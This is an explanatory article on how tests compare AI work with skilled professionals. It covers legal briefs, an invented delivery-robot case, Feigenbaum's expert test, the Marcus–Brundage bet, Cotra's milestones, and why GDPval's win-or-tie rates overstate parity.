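# Testing whether AI matches skilled professionals: legal briefs, working inventions and the problem of defining "as good as a professional"

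## What a brief, an invention and a test of professional skill involve

Tests of whether artificial intelligence (AI) matches skilled professionals compare an AI system's work with that of people who do the same thing for a living. Forecasters and researchers use such tests to track how fast AI is progressing. They often choose one demanding task, such as writing a persuasive legal brief in a case that no court has decided, or building a working device from only a statement of the problem. They reason that an AI that could do this would match a skilled professional.

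Whether AI matches skilled professionals depends on what "match" means. In 2026 the same generation of AI models won most blind comparisons with professionals but failed nearly all legal tasks under grading that gave no credit for partly correct work. Explaining how these results can both be true starts with what the professionals produce and what a tester has to decide before grading.

### What a legal brief contains

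A legal brief is a written argument that a party files with a court. In it, the party requests a particular ruling and supports the request with facts and legal authority. Legal authority means the statutes, earlier decisions and other sources of law that a court must follow or may find persuasive.

Courts prescribe the parts of a brief. Under the rules of the US Supreme Court (2026), the side challenging the lower court's decision must put the "questions presented" alone on the first page after the cover. The brief then lists the parties and, unless it is very short, the authorities it cites, and gives the basis for the Court's jurisdiction and the text of the laws involved. Next, a statement of the case sets out the material facts, with references to the record, which is the file of evidence and rulings from the courts below. The brief ends with a summary of the argument, the argument itself,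 and a conclusion stating the exact relief the party wants. The opposing side may skip the questions and the facts unless it is dissatisfied with how its opponent put them. It often is, because the choice of questions and facts is already part of the persuasion.

Federal appeals courts require much the same. Rule 28 of their procedural rules, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title VII. General Provisions (Rules 25-48)*, also requires the argument to state the standard of review for each issue, which is how closely the appeals court may re-examine what the lower court did. The appellant has 40 days from the filing of the record to serve its brief, the opponent has 30 days to answer, and the appellant may then reply within 21. A lawyer therefore normally has weeks to write a brief, and every brief after the opening one responds to a real opponent.

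A brief's readers are judges and their law clerks, the lawyers who assist a judge in chambers. Supreme Court advocates are expected to assume that all the Justices have read the briefs before the hearing. In the appeals courts, a clerk may well read them before the judge does. *Peek Behind the Curtain* describes how Judge Callahan of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has her clerks read the briefs, examine the record and write a "bench memo" that lays out the facts, issues and arguments. The Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* lists writing bench memos and verifying citations among a clerk's usual duties. Sheppard (2018), a law professor, specifies that clerks verify the citations in the litigants' own briefs, so a brief has to be accurate as well as persuasive.

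### An invented case: delivery robots in the park

In this invented case, a 1935 city ordinance reads, "No person shall bring a vehicle into a public park." A company sends knee-high, battery-powered robots along park footpaths at walking pace, carrying groceries. The city fines the company, the company appeals, and no controlling court has decided whether a delivery robot is a "vehicle". Lawyers call this a case of first impression, which is usually what people mean by a "novel" case when they ask whether an AI could write a brief in one.

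The ordinance is modelled on a puzzle that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart posed in 1958, when he imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a park. He argued that a word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which plainly covers automobiles, and a surrounding "penumbra" of debatable cases, such as bicycles and roller skates. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that nobody can apply even the core without knowing what the rule is for. He asked what Hart would do about a working military truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, treats the exchange as partly a dispute over whether to follow a rule's wording or its purpose, and the two sides in the robot case would disagree in roughly the same way.

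The city's lawyers would first argue that the robot is a vehicle because it carries goods over land on wheels. *The “No Vehicles in the Park” riddle solved by the U.S. Code* (Blackman, 2010) quotes the federal definition, which covers every "artificial contrivance" that people use or could use for transport on land. That definition governs federal statutes, so in a dispute about a city ordinance it is only evidence of how lawmakers use the word. A bill before the Wisconsin Legislature (2017) is better support because it dealt with delivery robots specifically. It defined "vehicle" as every device that may transport persons or property on a highway, and then expressly excepted delivery robots. The lawyers would argue that the exception would have been unnecessary unless the general definition already covered the robots, and that the city council can pass its own exception if it wants one.

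The company's lawyers would begin with the rule's purpose. Fuller suggested that a rule like this might exist to keep the park quiet or to save "carefree strollers" from injury, and a slow electric cart does little harm to either aim. The lawyers would also argue that the city's reading is too broad, since Blackman concludes that the federal definition covers baby carriages and wheelchairs, which no council meant to ban. Modern lawmakers tend to group the robots with pedestrians. The Virginia General Assembly gave them a pedestrian's rights and responsibilities on sidewalks and crosswalks, and the D.C. Council's *Operation of a personal delivery device* does nearly the same and adds that they are not vehicles. The Texas Legislature (2019) also provided that a compliant robot is not a vehicle. Finally, the ordinance carries a fine, and people deserve fair warning of what the law punishes.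 In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), which Schauer thinks almost certainly gave Hart his example, the Supreme Court held that an airplane was not a vehicle under a federal law on stolen vehicles.

The city can point out that the Texas provision applies only "for the purposes of this title", and that Texas and Washington both had to pass laws to get the result the company wants from a judge. The company can answer that legislatures often write exceptions merely to remove doubt.

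A court has to choose between these briefs, but a good lawyer could be proud of either. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) argues that opposing answers in law can both be of high quality if each meets the standards of the discipline, and notes that law schools train students to argue both sides of a novel case. Such disagreements are more common in appeal courts, because people seldom fight to the end over a question with an obvious answer. Schauer notes that the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn had recognized by 1930 that this makes litigated disputes a skewed sample. A tester therefore cannot grade a brief simply by whether its side won, since the side with the weaker brief may have had the stronger legal position.

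Even careful readers may favour one brief for reasons unrelated to the writing. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) found in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that moral purposes influenced how people read a rule when conditions favoured spontaneous judgment, while people in more analytic conditions kept closer to the text. Their experiments concerned rules rather than briefs, but it seems quite possible that a hurried grader would prefer the company's brief and a patient one the city's.

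Other parts of a brief, above all citations, are either right or wrong. If the company's lawyers had cited an Ohio statute that does not exist, the citation would have been fabricated (often called hallucinated). If they had cited the Texas provision as proof that delivery robots are not vehicles under any Texas law, the citation would have been misgrounded, meaning that the source exists but does not support the statement. Misgrounded citations are harder to catch because a clerk who looks up the provision will find it and has to read it closely to see the problem.

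### A device can be measured

Suppose, in another invented example, that a problem statement asks for a hand-powered pump that lifts 20 litres of water a minute from a well ten metres deep. Anyone with a bucket and a stopwatch can test whether a prototype does this. A prototype that lifts only 12 litres a minute has failed, whatever its designer argues.

Robotics contests have long had this advantage. *MacGyver Problems* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2018) describes the DARPA Robotics Challenge, run by a US defence research agency, in which robots had to turn valves, open doors, clear debris and break through a concrete panel with a tool. An observer can see whether the door is open. But the organisers chose those tasks, whereas an inventor has to work out what to build. Sarathy and Scheutz complain that such contests miss resourcefulness, the ability to improvise with limited means when a problem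 looks unsolvable. A test also measures only what somebody thought to specify. The pump might pass and then break within a week, or turn out to copy one already on sale.

### Feigenbaum's expert test

The idea of testing a machine against a specialist is older than today's AI models. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge converse with a hidden human and a hidden computer and try to tell them apart. The Turing test rewards breadth, since the conversation can cover any topic. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), Edward Feigenbaum wanted to test depth of reasoning instead. He had helped found the field of expert systems, programs that apply a large store of specialist knowledge to hard problems in one narrow area.

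His game has two players, a computer and an elite practitioner. The organisers choose three fields from natural science, engineering or medicine, for example astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. The human player in each field must be a member of the US National Academy. The judge, another Academy member from the same field, poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague, and then tries to identify the human. Repeating the game with different pairs of experts makes the result statistically stronger. The organisers may also limit the conversation to the field's jargon, so that a machine does not fail just because it is weak at everyday language.

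The computer passes if the judge in one of the three fields does no better than chance at telling it from the human. Feigenbaum took this threshold from the computer scientist Jim Gray, who had proposed winning Turing's original game 30% of the time. In *Some Scientific and Engineering Challenges for the Mid-term Future Of AI*, the abstract of a lecture the following year, Feigenbaum (2004) guessed that such challenges might take 20 to 30 years, or less.

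Feigenbaum noticed that a machine far better than any human would fail his test, because it would be easy to spot by its theories, which no person had reached. The test measures how closely a machine resembles an expert. That works tolerably well as a measure of quality up to the expert's level, but beyond it a machine can improve while resembling an expert less.

### Three choices in every test

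Such a test needs a task, a comparison and a grading rule. In Feigenbaum's test, the task is to answer a specialist's open-ended questions, the comparison is with a member of the National Academy, and the machine passes if the specialist can't tell the two apart. Changing any one of these can change the verdict on the same machine. The task might instead be an exam question, a brief written from a supplied file, or a month of somebody's job. Language models have already passed the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. The comparison might be with a leading advocate or with an average one on a busy day. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare many systems.

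The study by Salinas and colleagues illustrates all three choices. Sixteen American professors of contract law supplied questions like those first-year students bring to office hours, and the researchers selected 40. The professors wrote short answers, as did two AI systems from Google. In each of 2,918 comparisons, the professors then saw two answers, without knowing who or what had written them, and had to pick the one they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI answer in about 75% of the comparisons between an AI answer and a professor's. This result is weak evidence about briefs, since the answers were short and nobody had to work through a court record, and Salinas and colleagues limit their claims to the setting they tested. When graders can call a tie, researchers often report a win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the AI's work is judged better than the professional's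 or as good, which makes the AI look better than a plain win rate does.

A human baseline is the score professionals get on the same tasks under the same grading. It can change how we interpret an AI's result. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as likely to harm a student's learning, which is less worrying given that they flagged 12% of their colleagues' answers.

A rubric is a list of criteria, written in advance, against which a grader marks a piece of work. For the city's brief it might include "notes that the ordinance does not define 'vehicle'" and "deals with the Texas statute". Salinas and colleagues preferred blind comparison to rubrics partly because quality in open-ended writing is hard to reduce to a list. A rubric does let graders record what is missing, though, and they can total the results in two ways. Suppose an AI writes ten briefs and each meets 19 of 20 criteria.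 Its criterion pass rate, the share of individual criteria met, is 95%. Its all-pass rate, the share of briefs that meet every criterion, is zero. Graders might still prefer these briefs to ten lawyers' briefs in blind comparison if each lawyer's brief missed three criteria.

Expert graders are expensive, so researchers increasingly use one AI model to grade another's work. Salinas and colleagues first checked that Meta's Llama-4 Maverick reliably matched the majority choice of the professors in their study, then used it to rank more systems. It ranked all of them above the professors. Salinas and colleagues warn that AI graders can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and models from their own family.

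There are five competing views on how to make these choices. The first is that a short list of very hard tasks, agreed in advance, would settle the question. A bet between the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage is based on this idea. The second is that professionals should choose between AI work and their peers' work without knowing which is which. The third is stricter and holds that professional work must meet every requirement, since one false citation can discredit an otherwise excellent brief. The fourth is that only whole jobs should count, not single tasks. The fifth is a simpler standard for inventions, that the product must work.

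## The view that a short list of hard tasks would settle it

Predictions about AI often include a date but no test. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of generative AI, thinks Musk merely pushed the date back. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) adds that he offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times and got no response.

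Sceptics can also change which tasks they think machines can't do. In *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*, Wright (2026) recalls that people thought chess far too complex for any machine until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Less than twenty years later, a computer beat a leading Go player, and people still felt sure machines would never write poetry.

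The obvious remedy is to publish a list of tasks beforehand. Anyone can then check the result, and neither side can decide afterwards that a task never mattered. A varied list is also hard to prepare for narrowly. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* reproduces an earlier set of milestones that included a score above 90% on MATH, a fixed collection of mathematics problems. A developer can train for a score like that, but it is much harder to train one system for a film, a video game and a legal brief when nobody has yet chosen the film, the game or the case.

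### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made such a bet with Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Follow a previously unseen mainstream film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters.
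2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without hallucinating any cases.
6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert.
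7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both have pledged to donate their sums whatever happens, so the bet only decides who chooses the charity for the loser's donation.

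A panel of judges acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, which the two men put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The judges have broad discretion, may consult anyone and may take months. A task can count even if no system has attempted it, for example because there is no money in it. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, but some tailoring is allowed, since people also watch films before they write screenplays. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely.

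They say that four of the tasks might be expected of ordinary adults, two need the abilities of human experts, and four push the limits of the most proficient humans. They do not say which tasks belong to which group, but the list evidently follows that order, so the brief and the computer program are the two expert tasks.

The threshold of eight gives the prize-calibre tasks great weight. Brundage wins only if AI fails at no more than two tasks, so even if it manages everything else, it must succeed at one or more of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. If it fails at the brief, it must succeed at two of those three. The blogger Scott Alexander thought these terms were too favourable to Marcus. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2025* (2025), he worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but fall just short of a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would then beat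 the optimists even though progress had been faster than nearly all of them expected. Brundage would not lose the bet over the book alone, but he would if AI also failed at the screenplay and one other task.

So the overall result won't show much about how AI compares with professionals. By 2027 AI could write briefs as well as any lawyer in the country, and Brundage could still lose because no AI had written a great novel. Only the result on the fifth task would show how AI compares with lawyers.

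### Reading the brief criterion as a lawyer would

"Cogent" excludes a brief whose argument does not hold together, but a few well-organised pages on a settled point of law would meet that requirement. "Persuasive" is harder to apply because the wording doesn't specify who must be persuaded or what the brief should be compared with. A judge on the panel might ask whether the brief would move a court, whether it is better than the opponent's, or whether a practising lawyer would be content to sign it.

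"Without hallucinating any cases" is the only part that a clerk could check by looking things up. A single invented case fails the brief, but the condition covers only cases. Read literally, it would allow both the invented Ohio statute and the misgrounded Texas citation from the robot example. The obituary task is broader, since it excludes any obvious claim without a reliable source. A sensible panel that noticed a misgrounded citation would presumably mark it down under "cogent".

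The criterion also does not require a case of first impression, set a minimum length, or specify whether the system receives the record and relevant authorities or has to find them. It lacks the word "reliably", which appears in the tasks on novels and programs, and the requirement of "little or no human involvement", which applies to the three prize-calibre tasks. Brundage could argue that these last two omissions were deliberate, much as the city's lawyers argued from Wisconsin's express exception for robots. But they may well have been accidental, because Marcus had drawn up the examples for two earlier proposals, in 2023 and 2024, and perhaps nobody checked them for consistency.

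The question of human help matters because the allowance of ten person-weeks is more time than one lawyer could spend on an opening brief in the 40 days that the federal appeal rules allow. The allowance is harmless if it covers only adapting the system, but if it covers work on the brief itself, a lawyer could rewrite every page. The panel would surely reject a brief produced that way, but it would find it harder to judge one where a lawyer picked the arguments and the AI did the research and drafting.

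Marcus and Brundage clarified two of the other tasks. They amended the obituary task to require the length and quality of *New York Times* obituaries, which gives the judges published human work to compare against. The mathematics task changed after Daniel Litt raised concerns about its structure with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it. The AI must now convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into computer-checkable form and get all 20 right. The proofs must rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in libraries of computer-checkable mathematics, or within a limited amount of further reading. This restriction made the task easier in one respect, since it ruled out papers that depend on large bodies of unconverted work. The revision also fixed the number of attempts and the pass mark, neither of which the brief task specifies.

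Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, repeat the legal-brief criterion almost word for word and give an 85% probability that AI will meet it by the end of 2027. They are much more careful in defining success for an AI that spots illegal moves in videos of chess games. They require that testers first get ample opportunity to find its mistakes and that it miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations. They give no such details for briefs, so their 85% could refer to anything from a competent memo-length brief on familiar law to one that a Supreme Court specialist would envy.

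### One good brief or twenty

A reader of Marcus and Brundage noticed almost immediately that the bet had no set number of attempts. The reader wrote that you can always get "a single fluke", such as one brief that happens to contain no hallucinations, and that this leaves the bet open to cherry-picking.

The arithmetic supports the reader. Suppose a system invents a case in four briefs out of five, and each brief is independent of the others. If it passes by producing at least one clean brief out of 20, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. A far better system that gets each paper right 95% of the time would have only a 0.95²⁰ chance, or about 36%, of meeting the mathematics standard, which requires all 20 to be right.

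How much the fluke objection matters depends on who picks out the clean brief. A system that looks up its own citations and throws away the bad drafts has produced a clean brief by its own efforts, not by luck. But if a lawyer had to read all 20 drafts to find the good one, the lawyer did an important part of the work.

The natural reply is that the judges have discretion and can ask for more briefs. Marcus made a similar point when a reader asked about films with ambiguous endings, saying that the judges have latitude and that he would accept a good account of the considerations on each side. A defender of the bet might consider this reply at least partly fair, since no list can anticipate everything. But the list settles less in advance if the judges have to supply more of the test themselves.

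Bettors can fix the number of attempts, as Alexander had done in an earlier bet about AI images. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the bet used five prompts, including one for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. An AI would generate ten images for each prompt, and Alexander would win if three of the five prompts each produced at least one image that was correct in every detail. The bettors also named someone to decide if they disagreed.

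The bet still ran into problems. Scott Alexander claimed victory in September 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. The bettors had allowed robots in place of people because some image models refused to draw people. A critic complained that the robot farmer was not in a cathedral and that the llama had no bell on its tail. That December, forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90% chance that a model would win during 2023, but the question resolved "No". Alexander's opponent later conceded, in a comment on a post by Marcus, that counting only the best of ten images had made the task too easy for the AI.

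By the summer of 2025 Alexander had a much better claim to have won. Marcus accepted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had strong grounds for saying he had won on the specifics, but denied that this proved the broader claim that AI had mastered composing images from their parts. This is a serious problem for any list of tasks, because the loser can pay up and still deny that anything important has happened. Marcus and Brundage guarded against it better than Alexander did. They agreed beforehand that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, as in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can. They made no such agreement about what success at the brief alone would prove.

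The terms of a bet can be more precise when official statistics measure the outcome, as they do for economic growth but not for persuasiveness. A *growth bet* (2026) on whether the US economy will have a quarter of extremely fast growth excludes rebounds from recessions and names the official statistics that will decide it. If the figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will use the government's third estimate for that quarter. They also agreed to count only human beings in the population, in case official statistics one day include AI systems.

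### What happens when AI gets close

Vague wording in a task causes trouble mainly once AI comes close to doing it. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra ran into this problem when she scored ten of her own milestones for Planned Obsolescence (2026) that August. She had set them in January, with an easier task and a harder one in each of five areas: playing games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one.

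By August, AI had clearly met two of the ten milestones. Several systems had perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, so they had solved its hardest problem, and the model Claude Fable had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. Five milestones were still unmet, including organising a wedding for 100 guests, which Cotra thought AI was very far from managing. It was unclear whether AI had met the other three.

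One of the unclear cases was a birthday party for about 20 children. Cotra asked two AI models to help with the scoring, and their answers differed: Fable's was that an AI had probably organised such a party without anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that one probably had not. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer, but added that an AI might be able to do it if somebody took more trouble and spent more money than a birthday party is worth. The judges of the Marcus–Brundage bet could face the same difficulty, because they have to decide what is feasible within a generous budget even if nobody has tried. In her January forecasts for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's rule for doubtful cases was to allow the AI a budget of about what a person would charge for the same task, which for most briefs would be much less than a million dollars.

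Cotra's mathematics milestone was for AI to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference could publish. AI agents had by then found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. Cotra thought the milestone had clearly been met. Then several people told her that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. She eventually called the milestone ambiguous but beaten "in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. People might disagree about a legal brief in the same way if its research were excellent but its writing were tedious to read.

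Even the wording of a forecast can shift a little. In January Cotra wrote that an AI would have to win at the game *Slay the Spire 2* about as often as "a top player", with some time to learn. By August she was describing a top player who had been playing for 50 hours. The later version is better. AI fell well short of both, so the change didn't affect the result, but it easily could have if the AI had been close.

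The Olympiad result was clear because somebody else had set the problems and the maximum score was 42. Cotra gives a reason to be cautious about choosing only tasks like that. She picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them "disproportionately easier for AI systems". This is probably because developers can give a model endless practice on a task if a computer can mark the answers. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) treats the gap between such clean work and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

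A complete file, a fixed question and a list of forbidden errors would make the result of a test for briefs easier to agree on, but they would also remove some of what makes the work hard, such as finding out that the client has left out an important fact. Most forecasters would probably still tighten the criterion and accept that a pass then proves something narrower.

### Where the bet stands

At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the ten tasks, "or maybe any". An outside review, *2025 in AI predictions*, agreed that he had forecast this correctly and said AI could perhaps pass the reading task. In September 2026, Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero".

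That looks too low, at least as a description of how close AI has come. Agents that discover new proofs and get them through formal checkers are doing something very near the tenth task, although getting 20 papers out of 20 is a demanding standard. Much depends on what counts as solved. In his forecast for 2025, Marcus allowed that AI might not have "reliably" solved any of the tasks, and in September he complained that machines still make things up. If he would hold briefs to the same standard, he is asking for more than the fifth task literally requires. He is also a party to the bet and not one of its judges.

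Neither man has shown much sign of changing his mind. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Brundage as expecting, "very roughly", something clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027. In December 2026 Marcus told a technology conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Agency's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

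Forecasters initially sided with Marcus. In January 2025 the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance and Brundage 17%. At odds of ten to one, an ordinary gambler would have needed to be about 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side, but Brundage had pledged to donate the money anyway, so the stake is a weaker sign of his confidence. Forecasters on the same site gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance for the conversion of mathematical proofs. They mainly doubted that AI would manage eight tasks by 2027. In September 2025 Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* showed a 28% chance that an AI would solve more than four of the tasks that year, but none did.

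These forecasts all predate the advances Cotra scored in 2026, so they are a poor guide to the odds now. The judges may also take months after the deadline, which would push a decision into 2028. The judges may never have to rule on the brief, because three clear failures among the other nine tasks would decide the bet for Marcus.

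## The view that professionals should choose blind between AI work and their peers' work

Marcus and Brundage require a brief to be persuasive without specifying who has to be persuaded or what the brief should be compared with. A blind comparison specifies both. An experienced appeals lawyer reads two briefs for the same client, one by an AI and one by another lawyer, and chooses the one she would rather file. Many lawyers do this across many cases. If they choose the AI's brief about half the time, on this view the AI writes briefs as well as lawyers do, and nobody has to define "cogent" or "persuasive" first.

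### Why the profession's preference could be the standard

A court's decision cannot serve as an answer key for a brief, as the delivery-robot case illustrates. But experienced lawyers can tell good briefs from bad ones, even if they would struggle to write down how. A partner who picks one of two associates' drafts relies on this judgment, and clients pay for it. It is hard to see what the standard could be other than the considered preference of people who do the work.

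Blinding prevents bias from lawyers who expect AI work to be bad and from those who are too easily impressed by it. Comparing the AI's work with a peer's also gives every judgment a human baseline. A grader with a rubric might fail an AI's brief for missing a counterargument without learning that most lawyers would have missed it too.

The method also avoids the flaw that Feigenbaum noticed in his own test, that a machine far better than any expert would fail it. A judge who picks the better work would pick that machine's.

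### How GDPval works

OpenAI built a large test on this idea and named it GDPval, after gross domestic product. Tejal Patwardhan, one of its creators, told Axios that OpenAI finally had a way to measure performance "in the real world — not just on academic tests" (*Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025).

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each, it takes the four or five occupations that earn the most in total wages, among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. The resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, software developers, nurses, pharmacists and concierges, together earn about $3 trillion a year. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) calls it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, but *GDPval*'s breadth is useful for comparing AI with professionals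 in general.

People from these occupations then wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average, and about one in ten applicants got in. Each writer based a request on work from their career, usually attached reference files, and supplied a finished product, or "deliverable". Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each occupation.

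A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues shows one of the tasks. A concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a guide for colleagues on booking the club's guest accommodation. The concierge is given a list of the steps and a file of screenshots, and must produce a branded PDF that works on screen and on paper.

Patwardhan and colleagues report that the average task takes a professional about seven hours, although a table in their paper gives a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of five for the public tasks. The longest task takes 100 hours. The task writers estimated these times, and reviewers checked them.

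The grader, another professional from the same occupation, reads the request and the files, compares the AI's deliverable with the task writer's without knowing which is which, and rates the AI's as better, as good or worse. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. For the first results, each model attempted every public task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of nearly 2,000 judgments per model.

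The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognised the AI's work could have favoured either side. The comparison was also fairly demanding for the AI, since the professional it was compared with had written the request and knew exactly what it meant.

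GDPval's public set includes five tasks for lawyers. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists a legal brief among the work products on which it based GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues quote a lawyer with more than 15 years' experience who thought the legal tasks felt true to practice, with ambiguous facts, business goals alongside the legal questions, and realistic documents. But five tasks are too few to show much about how AI compares with lawyers, because if graders changed their minds about the AI's work on one task, its score for the whole profession could move by 20 percentage points.

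### Why 50% is not parity

In September 2025 the best model in the test was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders rated as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that models were beginning to approach parity with experts. Their later poster refers to a "50% parity line", but 50% is the wrong place for that line whenever graders can call a tie.

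Suppose two equally skilled lawyers, Ana and Ben, each write a brief in the same 100 cases. Graders call a tie in 30 cases, and each lawyer wins 35 of the rest. Each then has a win-or-tie rate of 65%. The two rates add up to 130% because every tie counts for both lawyers. If graders call a tie in a share *t* of comparisons, two equals will each have a win-or-tie rate of (1 + *t*)/2, which is 50% only if there are no ties.

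Counting a tie as half a win would solve the problem, because two equally skilled professionals would then always score 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues count ties this way when they measure how often graders agree, but not in their headline scores.

A win-or-tie rate is enough to calculate how often the professional won outright, even without the number of ties. Professionals won 52.4% of comparisons against Claude Opus 4.1, so the model could have won at most 47.6%. The professionals were therefore still ahead, and Axios' headline about bots elbowing out humans was premature.

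### Scores since 2025

Progress was already fast. Patwardhan and colleagues report a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, and 39.0% for GPT-5, released in summer 2025. By the 2026 poster, the top model had a win-or-tie rate of roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% for its new model.

Alongside these scores, the table shows how often the professional won outright and how often graders would have to call a tie for the AI to be only level with the professional. Both figures are calculated from the scores.

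| Model | Reported | Win-or-tie rate | Professional won | Ties needed for the AI to be merely level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% | 52.4% | Behind at any number of ties |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% | 32.7% | 34.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% | 19.7% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% | 17.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 15.1% | 69.8% |

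Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could have been slightly ahead of the professionals or slightly behind. For GPT-5.5 to be only level with them, graders would have had to call a tie in about 70% of comparisons, which is hard to believe of experts who spend an hour looking for differences. So by April 2026 the best models almost certainly won more of these comparisons than they lost.

Small gaps between models probably mean little, because with a few hundred tasks, chance could move a score by a few points. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI offers for harder questions, scored 82.3%, slightly below the ordinary GPT-5.5.

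OpenAI launched GDPval with an automated grader, which it described as less reliable than experts and did not use in their place. If OpenAI was still using expert graders in April 2026, these scores are based on the judgments of human professionals.

### A separate test with a similar name

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has adapted OpenAI's tasks into its own benchmark, GDPval-AA. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported GDPval-AA ratings but no win-or-tie rate. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748, Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, Sol's lead of 254 points over GPT-5.5 means it would win about 81% of comparisons between the two. That is a large improvement in three months, but Sol's rating does not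 by itself show how it compares with a lawyer.

Newer models do not always rate higher. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra was about 45 points below Sol, which corresponds to losing roughly 56% of comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task to Sol's 45, so it may have put less work into each deliverable.

The April figures seem to be the latest published win-or-tie rates. The evaluation tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* have no GDPval score. GDPval-AA was part of Artificial Analysis's main index in April, but by late October the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed it among the additional evaluations.

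### Law professors and their colleagues' answers

Salinas and colleagues applied the same method to law. Contract law professors preferred the AI's answer to a peer's about 75% of the time. The professors could not call a tie, so 50% would mean parity in this study.

Every professor chose the AI more often than not, and even the one least favourable to it did so 56% of the time. Individual professors' answers won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the AIs, so the best professor was about level with the AIs and most were far behind. The researchers invited 60 professors, and 16 took part. Those 16 were probably not a weak sample, since 38% of them taught at one of the 14 top-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of all those invited.

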